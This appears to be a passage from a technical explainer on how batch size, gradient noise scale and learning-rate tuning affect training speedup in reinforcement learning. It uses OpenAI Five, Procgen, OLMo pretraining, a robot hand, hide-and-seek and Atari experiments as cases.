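| Number of recent pools used to normalize advantages | Divide by k |

The last row covers the common practice of rescaling advantages by their estimated mean and standard deviation. These estimates should use the same amount of experience at every batch size, because estimates from a small batch alone are erratic. The recipe also requires the program to make only one pass over each pool. In principle, Adam's averaging periods should change too, but Hilton and colleagues found that this mattered little.

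### Experiments on sixteen games

Hilton and colleagues tested the recipe on Procgen, a set of 16 varied video games. They used phasic policy gradient (PPG) because it makes one policy pass over each pool by default. PPG is a relative of PPO that alternates policy training with a separate phase of auxiliary training. They reduced the number of parallel copies of a game from 256 to one by factors of four, which cut the batch from 8,192 time steps per update to 32. Every run lasted 100 million time steps, with three random seeds per setting.

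With all the adjustments, the final normalized scores at the largest and smallest batch sizes differed by 0.052 on average. Most of that gap came from one game, Heist, where the scores differed by 0.55 for reasons that further experiments did not explain. Without Heist, the average gap was 0.019. The largest batch size therefore gave nearly the same final score as the smallest with 256 times fewer updates, which is close to linear speedup over a wide range of batch sizes.

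The team then left out one adjustment at a time and measured how much this widened the gap between the default batch and each smaller one.

| Adjustment left out | Batch 4 times smaller | 16 times smaller | 64 times smaller | 256 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam learning rate | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Advantage normalization | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Age of the anchor | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

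The learning rate mattered by far the most. Scaling it in proportion to the batch size instead of the square root of the batch size also made performance less consistent, though the difference showed only after a large reduction in the batch. Advantage normalization had a clear effect only at the smallest batch.

The anchor's effect was statistically significant but small. In these experiments, PPO's double use of the old policy harmed performance much less than leaving the learning rate unchanged. It might matter more in ordinary PPO, since PPG is relatively insensitive to how strongly policy change is limited. The experiments also only reduced the batch size from its default. They show that the recipe works for small batches, but a developer adding machines increases the batch size towards the critical batch size, where no adjustment can preserve linear speedup.

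Separating the two jobs helps more when the data are old. In another experiment, Hilton and colleagues stored new experience and trained PPO on it only after a fixed delay. With the usual objective, even a short delay hurt performance, whichever policy they used as the old one. With separate policies, performance barely declined until the data were about eight pools (more than 500,000 time steps) old. Large training systems often use somewhat outdated data because their machines do not wait for one another.

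### Telling noise from poor settings

A batch far below the critical size can appear to exceed it if the developer does not retune the learning rate. Suppose the original batch is far below the noise scale and already has the best learning rate for plain gradient descent. In the quadratic model of the previous section, noise cancels half the progress each step would otherwise make. With the same learning rate, a larger batch can only recover that half, so the speedup cannot exceed 2. Making the batch eight times larger gives a speedup of 1.9, compared with nearly 8 if the learning rate is retuned. Adam's automatic rescaling reduces this loss of speedup but does not eliminate it.

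The Atari, Dota and Procgen experiments date from 2018 to 2021, before reinforcement learning became a standard way to train large language models. Li and colleagues found the same dependence on the learning rate in their 2026 language-model sweeps.

Shallue and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion for supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples or existing text. They trained 168,160 models on 35 combinations of network, dataset and optimizer, retuning the settings at every batch size. As the batch size grew, every combination showed linear speedup at first, then diminishing returns, and finally no further gain. They found that much of the earlier disagreement about large batches came from differences in tuning and training budgets. Many studies had tuned the learning rate at one batch size and used a rule of thumb for the rest, which favours batch sizes close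 to the tuned one.

The optimizer can also change the critical batch size, so the value depends on the training method as well as the task. Shallue and colleagues found that gradient descent with momentum performed the same as plain gradient descent at small batch sizes, but its speedup stayed linear up to much larger ones.

Scaling rules reduce tuning but cannot replace it. Shallue and colleagues found that the best learning rate often followed neither the linear nor the square-root rule, and sometimes fell as the batch grew. Malladi, whose earlier work had supported the square-root rule for Adam, later co-wrote *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*. The paper tested 216 combinations of rules for language-model pretraining and 648 for image classification with a newer optimizer, Muon. The best combination differed between the two tasks. In the language-model runs, both rules derived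 from theory did worse at the largest batch sizes than leaving every setting unchanged. McCandlish and colleagues had avoided this problem by using their formula only to choose where each search began.

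## The OpenAI Five experiment

McCandlish and colleagues did not have the resources to test a range of batch sizes on five-on-five Dota, the form of the game that OpenAI Five played. Berner and colleagues later ran a smaller comparison on it, using the same learning rate for every batch size, and found the 2.5-fold speedup. They also tested how much old or reused data harms training. Those results explain why a larger batch needed so many more machines.

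### How the system gathered and used experience

OpenAI Five learned by self-play, without records of human games. In 80% of training games, the latest version of the network controlled all the heroes on both sides. In the other 20%, it played against an older version of itself, because an agent that plays only its current self can forget how to beat other strategies. The training program kept a score for each old version and lowered that score when the current agent beat it, so the agent mostly faced old versions that were still hard for it to beat.

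Rollout machines ran the games on CPUs. They sent observations to a separate group of GPUs, which ran the network on about 60 observations at a time and returned the heroes' actions. After 256 time steps, or about 34 seconds of play, a rollout machine sent its data to an optimizer GPU and continued the same game. Those 34 seconds of play took about a minute of real time because the team ran the games at half speed, which let them fit slightly more than twice as many games on the same machines.

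For each update, each optimizer GPU drew 120 random samples, or 1,920 time steps, from its buffer of incoming data. The optimizers updated the parameters with Adam. A new version of the parameters became available every 32 updates, and the GPUs that chose actions fetched it. Each time step covered all five heroes on a team, so the project's largest batches, of nearly three million time steps, contained almost 15 million individual decisions.

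### OpenAI Five and Rerun

The main run lasted from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019 but included only about 180 days of training, because the team sometimes had to restart or go back to an earlier version. By the time of the match against the world champions, the optimizers had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of compute. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day.

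In August 2018, an earlier version had lost to professional players at The International, the game's main tournament. In an April 2019 post, OpenAI attributed the later victory to eight times more training compute. The project was already using nearly all its machines for this one agent, so the team got the extra compute by training longer. The final agent won 99.9% of its games against the August version. This shows a gain from more total compute, but not what eight times as many machines would have done in the same period.

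The main run cannot show the effect of batch size either, because other things changed along with it. The batch varied between about one and three million time steps as machines became available. The team also more than tripled the number of parameters, added heroes and items, and moved to new releases of Dota 2. At each of these changes, they transferred the learned parameters into the new network, a procedure they called surgery, and continued training.

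To check how much time and compute surgery had saved, OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch with the final network and the final version of the game. The run, called Rerun, used 512 optimizer GPUs and a batch of 983,040 time steps. It took two months and 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the main run's compute, and the resulting agent won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

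The paper gives inconsistent dates for Rerun. According to the main text, it ran from 18 May to 12 June 2019, which is less than four weeks. An appendix gives the end date as 12 July, which fits the stated duration of two months. The appendix is probably right, because the team's schedule of settings includes a change on day 42.

The compute figures for both runs count only the optimizer GPUs, which made up roughly 30% of the total cost. About 30% went to the GPUs that chose actions, another 30% to the processors that ran the games, and the remaining 10% to overhead such as evaluation.

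### Rating the agents

Measuring the speedup to a fixed level of skill requires a rating that is comparable across runs. Berner and colleagues assembled 83 reference agents, mostly versions saved during the training of OpenAI Five, and rated them by having them play each other. The highest rating, 254, went to the version that beat the world champions. The team's handwritten script, which could beat beginners but not amateurs, scored about 105.

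During each experiment, a separate set of computers downloaded the newest version of the agent and played it against reference agents with fixed ratings. Where possible, these opponents were rated within 10 points of the new version, because a game whose winner is nearly certain provides little information. After 750 games, the computers recorded the version's rating and repeated the process with the latest version.

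This produced a new rating about every two hours, or roughly every 120 versions at the normal pace of about one version a minute. The exact time when a run crossed a threshold is therefore slightly uncertain.

### The batch-size experiment

Training at OpenAI Five's full scale was too expensive to repeat with several batch sizes, so the team used a baseline one eighth the size of Rerun, with a batch of 122,880 time steps. Each experiment covered roughly the first week of training.

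| | Baseline | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Time steps per update | 122,880 | 983,040 |
| Optimizer GPUs | 64 | 512 |
| GPUs choosing actions | 64 | 512 |
| Processors running games | 6,400 | 51,200 |

Berner and colleagues tested six batch sizes, each double the one before, from about 61,000 to almost two million time steps. They label these as frames in their chart, but a time step covers four frames of the game. They changed the batch size by changing the number of optimizer GPUs and scaled the other groups of machines to match. They kept all other settings at their baseline values.

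The researchers chose four TrueSkill thresholds, 100, 125, 150 and 175, which they call arbitrary, and left a threshold out of a chart when its uncertainty was too large. The batch-size chart shows 100, 125 and 175. Larger batches sped up training across the whole range tested, but by less than the increase in compute. With Rerun's batch size, the agent reached 175 about 2.5 times faster than the baseline, measured in versions. The speedup was smaller at 100.

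The team had hoped for linear speedup, based on earlier work on gradient noise. McCandlish and colleagues had measured a noise scale of at least 10 million for five-on-five Dota. If the critical batch size were also 10 million, the trade-off curve would predict a speedup of about 7.4 when the batch size increased from 123,000 to 983,000 time steps. But that noise scale describes a whole training run, while the speedup experiments covered only the beginning of training. McCandlish and colleagues could give only a lower bound for the critical batch size itself, which was the batch size the Dota team was using.

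The published learning curves plot skill against versions, not days. The speedup in days was probably similar, since each optimizer GPU processed the same amount of data per update at every batch size.

### What the speedup cost

Eight times the parallel compute sped up training to TrueSkill 175 by a factor of 2.5, so total compute rose by a factor of 8 / 2.5 = 3.2, assuming each version took the same time at both batch sizes. A developer who could train the agent for $1 million with the smaller batch would pay about $3.2 million to train it in 40% of the time. On average, each of the three doublings from the baseline batch size to Rerun's made training about 1.36 times faster and 47% more expensive.

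Berner and colleagues used the speedup to estimate how long Rerun would have taken with the baseline batch size. Rerun took two months, so a speedup of 2.5 gives an estimate of five months. They thought it would probably have taken longer, because the speedup seemed to increase with skill, presumably as the problem became harder, and most of Rerun took place at ratings above 175.

The large batch would be more efficient by comparison if training with the small batch took longer. The table shows how much time and compute the baseline would have needed to match Rerun, which took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, for different average speedups over the whole run. Only the first row uses the speedup the team measured, and it assumes that speedup held throughout training.

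| Average speedup of Rerun's batch | Time with the baseline batch | Optimizer compute with the baseline batch, in petaflop/s-days | Rerun's compute relative to this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5 months | 47 | 3.2 times |
| 4 | 8 months | 75 | 2 times |
| 8 | 16 months | 150 | the same |

If the speedup at TrueSkill 175 held throughout training, about two thirds of Rerun's compute went toward finishing sooner. If the speedup instead averaged nearly eightfold, the larger batch shortened training by over a year with almost no extra compute.

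### Training on old data

A training game could take up to two hours. If the optimizers had waited for complete games played with the latest parameters, they could have made only one update every two hours. Early in the project, the team instead kept the optimizers running while rollout machines played whole games and then sent in the data. The data could be several hours old when they arrived, and the parameters had been updated thousands of times by then, so the resulting gradients were often useless or harmful.

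Berner and colleagues call this problem staleness. If version N of the parameters generated a sample and the optimizers are now updating version M, the sample's staleness is M − N. Sending data every 256 time steps reduced staleness to between 0 and 1 in the final system.

To measure the effect of staleness, the team made each rollout machine add its new data to a queue and send the oldest data in the queue. They tried queues of up to 32 places, and staleness rose roughly linearly with queue length. Learning was already significantly slower at a staleness of about 8 versions, which is only 256 updates, or several minutes in a run lasting months. The researchers had expected such a delay to matter little because their batches were very large and their learning rate was low.

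One likely reason is that, when the data are old, ordinary PPO keeps the new policy close to an outdated one. Hilton and colleagues addressed this problem two years later by separating the old policy's two roles, but they tested their solution on far simpler games.

Removing staleness entirely also slowed training. In one run, the optimizers used only play from the latest version, and used each sample at most once. This agent learned about as much per version as the baseline, but took nearly three times as many days to reach TrueSkill 150 because its machines had to wait for one another. The baseline's staleness of 0 to 1 therefore did almost no harm per update and allowed many more updates per day.

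### Training on the same data repeatedly

The optimizers drew samples at random from their buffers, so they could use some more than once. The team defined sample reuse as the rate at which the optimizers consumed samples divided by the rate at which new ones arrived. To raise it, the team left the optimizers unchanged and cut the number of machines generating gameplay to a half, a quarter and an eighth.

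A sample reuse of two or three slowed training by a factor of two. The run with an eighth of the usual rollout machines did worst. Its measured reuse was about 6.3, and the agent seems to have levelled off below TrueSkill 75, well short of the hand-written script. Fewer than half the experiments in this series reached TrueSkill 175, so the team reported speedups only for 100 and 125.

Repetition may not be the only cause. Berner and colleagues point out that with fewer rollout machines, fewer games were in progress at once, so the data were also less varied. The data must also have been older. Each buffer held 4,096 samples, enough for about 34 updates without reuse. At a reuse of 6.3, refilling the buffer would take about 215 updates, during which the policy would go through nearly seven versions. If the oldest samples left first, the average sample was more than three versions old. The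 experiment therefore shows the effect of using fewer rollout machines, but it does not isolate the effect of repetition.

The team also tried doubling the number of rollout machines, which reduced the measured reuse to 0.57. After about 5,000 versions, this agent was ahead of all the others in the series, including the baseline. Discarding some data can help because, with random draws, an average reuse of 1 still means that the optimizers use some samples twice and miss others, and a larger supply makes repeats rarer. The gain was small for twice as many rollout machines.

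### Why the larger batch needed more play

These results rule out the obvious ways to get a large batch without generating play eight times as fast. The simplest is to keep the baseline's rollout machines and wait eight times as long for each batch to fill. The agent would then need 2.5 times fewer updates, but each would take eight times as long, so it would take about 3.2 times as long as the baseline to reach TrueSkill 175.

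A developer could instead maintain the pace of updates by adding only optimizer GPUs. Based on the approximate shares of spending on the main run, using eight times as many optimizers would multiply the hourly cost by 3.1 instead of 8. But the optimizers would then consume data eight times as fast as the rollout machines produced it, and the agent failed to learn at that level of reuse. A larger batch would not solve this, because averaging reduces error only if the additional samples contain new information.

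Halving the number of rollout machines and the GPUs that serve them would save about 30% of the hourly bill, but if the resulting sample reuse of 2 made training take twice as long, the total cost would rise by 40%. Filling the batch from a store of earlier play would combine the problems of old samples and sample reuse.

The main run also reused data at times. Its reuse level varied between 0.8 and 2.7 as the relative speeds of the machine groups fluctuated, while in Rerun the team kept it between 1.0 and 1.1.

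### Uncertainty in the measured speedup

Berner and colleagues did not have enough compute to tune the learning rate separately for each batch size. They mention this as a caveat to the sublinear result, and it could account for much of the shortfall. Suppose both batches were far below the noise scale and the learning rate was ideal for the baseline. In the quadratic model, a batch eight times as large would then allow steps eight times as long. With the same learning rate, Adam's automatic rescaling would make the steps only √8, or about 2.8, times as long, and the speedup would be about 4.7. If the baseline's learning rate was far too low, the speedup could fall to about 2.8, close to the measured value.

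But the experiment could also overstate the advantage of the larger batch. The baseline started with the same learning rate as Rerun, and the team had arrived at Rerun's settings while training OpenAI Five on batches of one to three million time steps. A rate suited to those batches would probably be too high for the baseline. Retuning would then speed up the baseline and reduce the larger batch's advantage to less than 2.5. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

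Random variation between runs adds a smaller uncertainty. The team trained the baseline four times with identical settings, and the ratings typically differed by about 2 TrueSkill points. They lacked the resources to repeat the other experiments, so they assumed the same variation there. To estimate the error in when a run reached a threshold, they counted the versions it needed to get from 2 points below the threshold to 2 points above it. They then combined the errors of the two runs being compared to get the error in the speedup. In an invented example, if the baseline reaches a TrueSkill of 175 after 5,000 versions (±4%) and the larger batch reaches it after 2,000 (±5%), the speedup is 2.5 with an error of about 6%.

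This method assumes that runs with a large batch vary as much as runs with a small batch. It also can't detect a single run that goes badly wrong. In a separate experiment on the number of heroes, the agent with the fewest heroes did far worse than the rest for its first 4,000 versions. The team did not investigate in detail, but suspected an instability in that run. A similar instability at one batch size would have distorted the speedup measured there by much more than the estimated error.

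The most serious limitation is that the experiment stopped so early. A rating of 175 is well above the hand-written script's but 79 points below that of the agent that beat the world champions. This difference is more than nine times the gap at which the stronger side wins 80% of games. The ratings the team recorded when it changed Rerun's settings show how much training remained.

| Day of Rerun | Versions completed | TrueSkill |
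|---|---|---|
| 13 | 15,000 | 210 |
| 20 | 23,000 | 232 |
| 33 | 43,000 | 245 |
| 42 | 54,000 | 258 |

Rerun had passed a TrueSkill rating of 175 before day 13 of roughly 55, so the measured speedup applies to less than the first quarter of the run. Berner and colleagues therefore call their results inconclusive about whether a large batch gives linear speedup for most of training.

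## Why the speedup was small early in training and grew later

The gradient-noise theory predicts a small speedup early in training and a larger one later if the noise scale rises as the agent improves. It did rise in five-on-five Dota, where McCandlish and colleagues measured a noise scale of 100,000 at the start of training and 24 million on average. But Berner and colleagues did not retune the learning rate for each batch size, which could also have reduced the speedup. The published results don't fully separate the two explanations.

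### Why the gradients became noisier

Early in training, when the heroes still wander aimlessly, the agent can learn the same few basics from nearly every game, such as collecting gold and staying alive, so gradients from different games point in similar directions. Once it has learned these basics, what it still has to learn depends on which heroes are playing, what items they carry and what the opponents are doing. The agent may learn from one game when a particular hero should retreat, while most other games in the batch contain no such situation. If the variance of the gradients stayed constant, a 240-fold rise in the noise scale would mean that the mean gradient had become about 15 times shorter.

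Self-play probably helps keep the variance high. The opponent improves along with the agent, so the outcome of a game stays uncertain.

The noise scale of one-on-one Dota also started at 100,000 but averaged only 300,000, one eightieth of the five-on-five figure. The full game's greater complexity therefore had little effect on the noise until the agent had learned something. McCandlish and colleagues suspect that the difference arose because situations in the full game are more varied.

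They observed the same effect more directly on their house-number classifier. At different points in training, they computed gradients from batches of various sizes, moved the parameters along each gradient by the distance that lowered the loss most, and recorded how much the loss fell. Small batches were enough for nearly the best possible improvement early in training, but only larger batches achieved it later.

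Lowering the learning rate can also raise the noise scale, even if the task gets no harder. The Dota team began cutting Rerun's learning rate to a tenth on day 42, which may have helped make a large batch more useful from then on.

### Comparing the theory with the measured speedup

Neither paper compares these noise scales with the 2.5-fold speedup, but the trade-off curve makes it easy to do. For an increase from the baseline's 122,880 time steps to Rerun's 983,040, the curve gives

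speedup = (1 + B_crit/122,880) / (1 + B_crit/983,040)

The speedup is 1.6 if the critical batch size equals the noise scale at the start of training, 100,000. A critical batch size of about 270,000 gives the measured speedup of 2.5, and one equal to the average noise scale, 24 million, gives 7.7 out of a possible 8. So the same model can give both a modest speedup early in training and a nearly linear one later.

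These predictions do not depend much on the noise scale being accurate. In one-on-one Dota, the noise scale was twice the critical batch size at the start of training and a tenth of it on average. If it were off by the same factors in the five-on-five game, the predicted speedups would be 1.3 and almost exactly 8.

The speedup in reaching a threshold covers all the training up to that point, so it lags behind the current benefit of a large batch. In the hypothetical example below, training has three stages, each of which would take 1,000 updates with exact gradients.

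| Noise scale during the stage, in time steps | Updates with the baseline batch | Updates with Rerun's batch | Speedup within the stage | Speedup since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,814 | 1,102 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,138 | 2,017 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 10,000,000 | 82,380 | 11,173 | 7.4 | 6.5 |

By the end of the second stage, the larger batch has sped up training 3.5 times overall, and 4.5 times within that stage alone. The baseline also makes most of its updates in the last stage, where the larger batch helps most. The speedup could therefore be small in the first week and much larger over the whole run, as Berner and colleagues speculated.

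If this explanation is right for Dota, the noise scale must have averaged only about 270,000 until the agent reached TrueSkill 175, then risen very steeply. This cannot be confirmed from the published numbers, which include the noise scale at the start and its average over training, but not its value at each rating.

#### Time steps and observations

The comparison also assumes that both papers count experience in the same unit, which they probably don't. McCandlish and colleagues report the five-on-five noise scale "per frame" and batch sizes for games as numbers of observations. Their lower bound of 8 million for the critical batch size is the batch size the Dota team was using, but Berner and colleagues report that the batch never exceeded 3,145,728 time steps.

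Each time step contains an observation for each of the five heroes on a team. If the earlier paper counted these separately, its 8 million observations were 1.6 million time steps, which is within the range the researchers used. It may instead have counted game frames, of which there are four per time step. That would give 2 million time steps, which also fits. Neither paper gives a conversion.

Dividing the noise scale by five gives 20,000 time steps at the start of training and 4.8 million on average. The predicted speedups become 1.1 and 6.8, so the measured 2.5 still falls between them. But the match with the starting noise scale is less close, because the critical batch size that gives a speedup of 2.5 is now 13 times that noise scale instead of 2.7 times.

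### The untuned learning rate

If the noise scale was instead already large in the first week, the fixed learning rate might have hidden a much bigger speedup that a properly tuned comparison would have shown. Li and colleagues later isolated such an effect in a language model, but nobody ran that control experiment on Dota.

The quadratic model gives a rough idea of how much a fixed learning rate could have hidden. Let s be the speedup with the best learning rate at each batch size. The best step for the larger batch is s times as long as the best step for the baseline, but Adam automatically lengthens the step only by √s. If a is the baseline's learning rate divided by the best rate for its batch, the model gives

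measured speedup = (2√s − a) / (2 − a)

The table applies this formula to the measured speedup of 2.5. The calculation leaves out momentum and treats the noise scale as constant up to TrueSkill 175.

| Baseline's learning rate | Speedup if both batches had been tuned | Critical batch size this implies, in time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Far too low | 6.3 | 2.9 million |
| Best for its batch | 3.1 | 410,000 |
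| 1.5 times too high | 1.9 | 140,000 |

The measurement is thus compatible with a critical batch size anywhere from about 140,000 to 3 million. 270,000 is a reasonable central estimate only if the fixed learning rate suited both batch sizes about equally well.

A growing noise scale would make the speedup rise between TrueSkill 100 and 175 even if every run were perfectly tuned. A fixed learning rate would not be enough by itself, because the formula gives the same speedup at every threshold if neither the noise scale nor the best learning rate changes during training.

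The fixed learning rate could make the speedup grow if the best rate fell as the agent improved. The rate might start too low for the baseline and end too high, and a rate that is too high hurts training more with a small batch because the gradients are noisier. When both batch sizes are far below the noise scale, the formula gives speedups from 2.8, for a rate far too low, to 8.3, for a rate 1.5 times too high. But even 2.8 is above the measured 2.5, and the speedup at TrueSkill 100 was smaller than that. The formula is too rough for a gap of 0.3 to mean much, but the lower speedup at TrueSkill 100 is harder to reconcile with a noise scale that was large from the start.

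Both effects may well have been present. As the noise scale grows, the best learning rate falls faster for a small batch than for a large one, so a fixed rate exaggerates the large batch's advantage later in training. The growth of the noise scale is the better explanation for why the speedup increased, because McCandlish and colleagues measured that growth independently. It is much less clear how large the speedup at 175 would have been with tuned learning rates.

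### How late is a TrueSkill of 175?

A rating of 175 is more than two thirds of the way from random play to the agent that beat the world champions, but it comes much earlier than that in training. Rerun gained about 16 points a day over its first 13 days and fewer than 2 points a day over the next 29. Berner and colleagues suggest that the early climb is fast because it is easier to learn to beat bad players consistently than good ones. All the thresholds in the batch-size chart fall within this climb, so the chart compares the first few days of training with slightly later ones.

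How steep the trend looks also depends on the rating scale. A different rating system could space the same agents differently along the axis, but the speedup to any particular agent's strength would be the same. There is little justification for extending the trend in a straight line from ratings of 100 and 175 to 254, because gaining a point takes far more training near the top of the scale than near the bottom.

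### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The clearest test would be to tune the learning rate separately at each batch size and continue every run to a high rating, such as 250. If the tuned speedup from the baseline to Rerun's batch size was still about 2.5 at a rating of 175 and approached 8 at 250, the growth of the noise scale would explain the results. If it was already close to 8 at 175, the untuned learning rate would be the main reason for the small speedup. The Dota team never published such a sweep. Testing six batch sizes with five learning rates each would take 30 runs, and if each run used as much compute as Rerun, the total would be nearly six times the compute of OpenAI Five.

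A test that needs less compute could start from saved versions of one agent, for example at ratings of 100, 175 and 240. The team could train copies of each version for a few days with different batch sizes and learning rates. This would directly measure how much a larger batch helps at each stage, without repeating the earlier training. A team at the Allen Institute for AI later used this approach on language models to decide how the batch size should grow during training.

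### Growing the batch during training

If large batches are wasteful early in training, a developer can start with a small batch and add machines as the noise scale rises. McCandlish and colleagues worked out the best schedule by asking how many extra samples it takes to save one update.

With batch size B, making as much progress as one exact update takes 1 + B_noise/B updates and B_noise + B samples. Making the batch one sample larger therefore costs one additional sample and saves B_noise/B² updates, so

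samples per update saved = B² / B_noise

If this price were higher in one part of training than in another, the developer could shrink the batch in the expensive part, enlarge it in the cheap part, and finish in fewer updates with the same number of samples. The best schedule keeps the price constant, which is why the batch should grow with the square root of the noise scale. The trade-off curve then becomes

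(S/S_min − 1) (E/E_min − 1) = γ

γ = (average of √B_noise)² / (average of B_noise)

If the noise scale stays constant during training, γ is 1 and the curve is the ordinary one. The more the noise scale varies, the lower γ is. In the house-number classifier, the critical batch size grew roughly with the square root of the number of updates, which gives γ = 0.96. At the balanced point of the curve, a fixed batch needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of samples. A growing batch would save only 1% of each.

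Even with the hundredfold rise in the three-stage example, where γ is 0.60, the best balanced schedule saves only 11% of both updates and samples compared with the balanced fixed batch. The schedule uses batches of about 610,000, 1.9 million and 6.1 million time steps.

McCandlish and colleagues tested a growing batch on the house-number classifier by periodically measuring the noise scale and adjusting the batch size accordingly. Training became modestly more efficient. At large batch sizes, the number of updates fell by more than the theory predicted, but the learning rate was rising with the batch size. Starting with a low learning rate often helps large-batch training, so some of the gain may have come from the low starting rate rather than the growing batch.

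#### A test in language-model pretraining

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* describes a larger test on OLMo, a family of open language models. The test was on pretraining, where a model learns to predict existing text, so the data do not depend on the model's behaviour. The Allen Institute researchers took saved versions of models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and continued training each with several batch sizes, using the square-root rule for the learning rate. They compared the losses after another 2 billion tokens (pieces of text) and defined the critical batch size as the largest batch whose loss was no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller batch.

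This definition is stricter than the one used for Dota, where training at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of samples. By the stricter definition, the critical batch size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly, and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The pattern was similar in both models.

The researchers then trained the smaller model with a growing batch, which started at 1,024 documents per update and doubled at 168 billion tokens and again at 503 billion. They compared this with constant batches of 1,024 and 4,096 documents. All three runs used 608 billion tokens of pretraining and another 50 billion in a final stage with a falling learning rate.

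| Batch, in documents | Updates saved | Final training loss | Loss on correct answers to test questions, in bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | 0% | 2.5486 | 0.9999 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.5433 | 1.0076 |
| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.5506 | 1.0193 |

If every update takes equally long, the growing batch makes training about 1.75 times faster without using more data. The researchers conclude that growing the batch avoids the damage done by a batch that is too large at the start, but their evidence is weak. The researchers trained only one model per schedule, and the final training losses all lie within 0.01 of one another, their own threshold for treating losses as equal. The constant large batch took a quarter as many updates as the small one and reached almost the same training loss. It did worse on the test questions, but the small batch also beat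 the growing one on those.

For an agent like OpenAI Five, growing the batch would also mean adding machines to play the game. A developer who rents computers could rent fewer at the start, but one who owns a fixed cluster would benefit only if other projects could use the idle machines. The savings may be small in either case because the inefficient early stage is short. In the three-stage example, using the baseline batch for the first stage and Rerun's batch for the rest would take 6% fewer time steps but 5% more updates than using Rerun's batch throughout.

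## Experiments on robots, multi-agent games and value-based methods

OpenAI also used its Dota training software to teach a robot hand to turn a block. Using eight times as many machines made training about 5.5 times faster on this task, compared with 2.5 times for Dota. Other policy-gradient experiments also came closer to linear speedup than Dota did, but some runs with tens of thousands of simulated robots stopped benefiting from larger batches. In value-based methods, too large a batch can make learning worse, which the gradient-noise theory does not predict.

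### A robot hand

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues used PPO to train a policy in simulation, then ran it on a real five-fingered robot hand. The policy had to rotate a block to a requested orientation. After each success it received a new goal, until the hand dropped the block, and the team counted the successes in a row. Their standard setup used eight GPUs to compute gradients and 6,144 processor cores to run simulations, and produced about two years of experience per hour.

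The team tested the effect of scale by changing the number of GPUs and cores together. They kept the batch on each GPU fixed, so the effective batch size grew with the number of GPUs. They measured speedup in hours. They do not mention retuning the learning rate for this comparison.

| GPUs | Goals in a row to reach | Speedup | Critical batch size this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 20 | 5.5 | 1.8 times the eight-GPU batch |
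| 8 to 16 | 40 | 1.8 | 8 times the eight-GPU batch |

The estimates in the last column come from applying the trade-off curve to the measured speedups, assuming that every update takes equally long. The critical batch size seems to have more than quadrupled between the two targets. The second estimate is very rough, because a speedup of 1.7 instead of 1.8 would lower it from 8 to 4.7, but that is still well above the first estimate of 1.8. So, as with Dota, large batches became more useful for the hand as performance improved. The team saw diminishing returns beyond 16 GPUs.

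The speedup may be larger for the hand partly because its comparison started from a single GPU, whereas the Dota baseline already had 64. A smaller batch can grow more before it reaches the critical size.

The training data were also unusually varied. To prepare the policy for a real hand, the team randomized friction, masses, gravity and other physical properties in each simulation. This raised the experience needed for the same performance from about 3 years to about 100 years. According to the theory, such variety makes gradients noisier and large batches more useful. The team did not test this by comparing batch sizes without randomization.

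### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learn to build shelters, the seekers learn to climb in using ramps, and the hiders then learn to lock the ramps away before the seekers can move. The researchers call this last behaviour stage 4 and use it as the target for comparing batch sizes.

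With the default batch of 64,000 chunks of ten time steps each, the agents reached stage 4 after 132 million episodes and 34 hours. Larger batches made training much quicker because the agents needed fewer updates. With batches of 32,000 chunks or more, the number of episodes needed changed only slightly, so doubling the batch nearly halved the number of updates. With 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, training never converged.

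The trade-off curve doesn't predict this failure, because a small batch should only need more updates. A fixed learning rate is one possible cause. If the team used Adam with a learning rate ideal for 64,000 chunks, and the noise scale was far larger than any of these batches, then halving the batch in the quadratic model would make each step 1.4 times the ideal length and increase the number of episodes needed by about 20%. Quartering the batch would make each step twice the ideal length, and the model predicts no progress with steps that long.

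This matches the reported pattern, but the model's prediction at twice the ideal step is known to be too pessimistic. Baker and colleagues also do not say whether they retuned the learning rate, and the agents trained with small batches may never have found the strategies they needed. In either case, a batch can be too small for the given settings, even if it is far below the critical size.

### Atari on a single server

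Stooke and Abbeel (2018), in *Accelerated Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether several standard algorithms could learn Atari games from many copies running in parallel. With A2C, they increased the number of copies from 16 to 512, which increased the batch from 80 to 2,560 frames, and they scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. After the same number of frames, scores were mostly similar with 1/32 as many updates, though the agents learned gradually less per frame at the largest scales, as the theory predicts.

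A simple measurement linked this loss to gradient noise. At each update, Stooke and Abbeel compared the gradient of the whole batch with the gradient of half of it. If both halves are almost pure noise, they point in unrelated directions, and the cosine of the angle between the half-batch and full-batch gradients is 1/√2, or about 0.71. In terms of the noise scale, it should be roughly

√( (1 + B_noise/B) / (1 + 2B_noise/B) )

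This is 0.82 when the batch size B equals the noise scale and approaches 1 for much larger batches. In the experiments, the cosine was close to 0.71 for small batches and significantly higher for large ones. Stooke and Abbeel found that the rise clearly accompanied the decline in learning per frame.

Using eight GPUs instead of one reduced the time for A2C to process 50 million time steps from 3.8 hours to 0.59, a factor of 6.4. This factor measures throughput, not how much sooner A2C reaches a given score. Over 49 games, the median score relative to human play fell from 0.65 with 16 copies to 0.48 with 128, so some of the extra throughput may not have made learning faster. The average score rose from 2.5 to 8.0, but a few games with very high scores can dominate an average.

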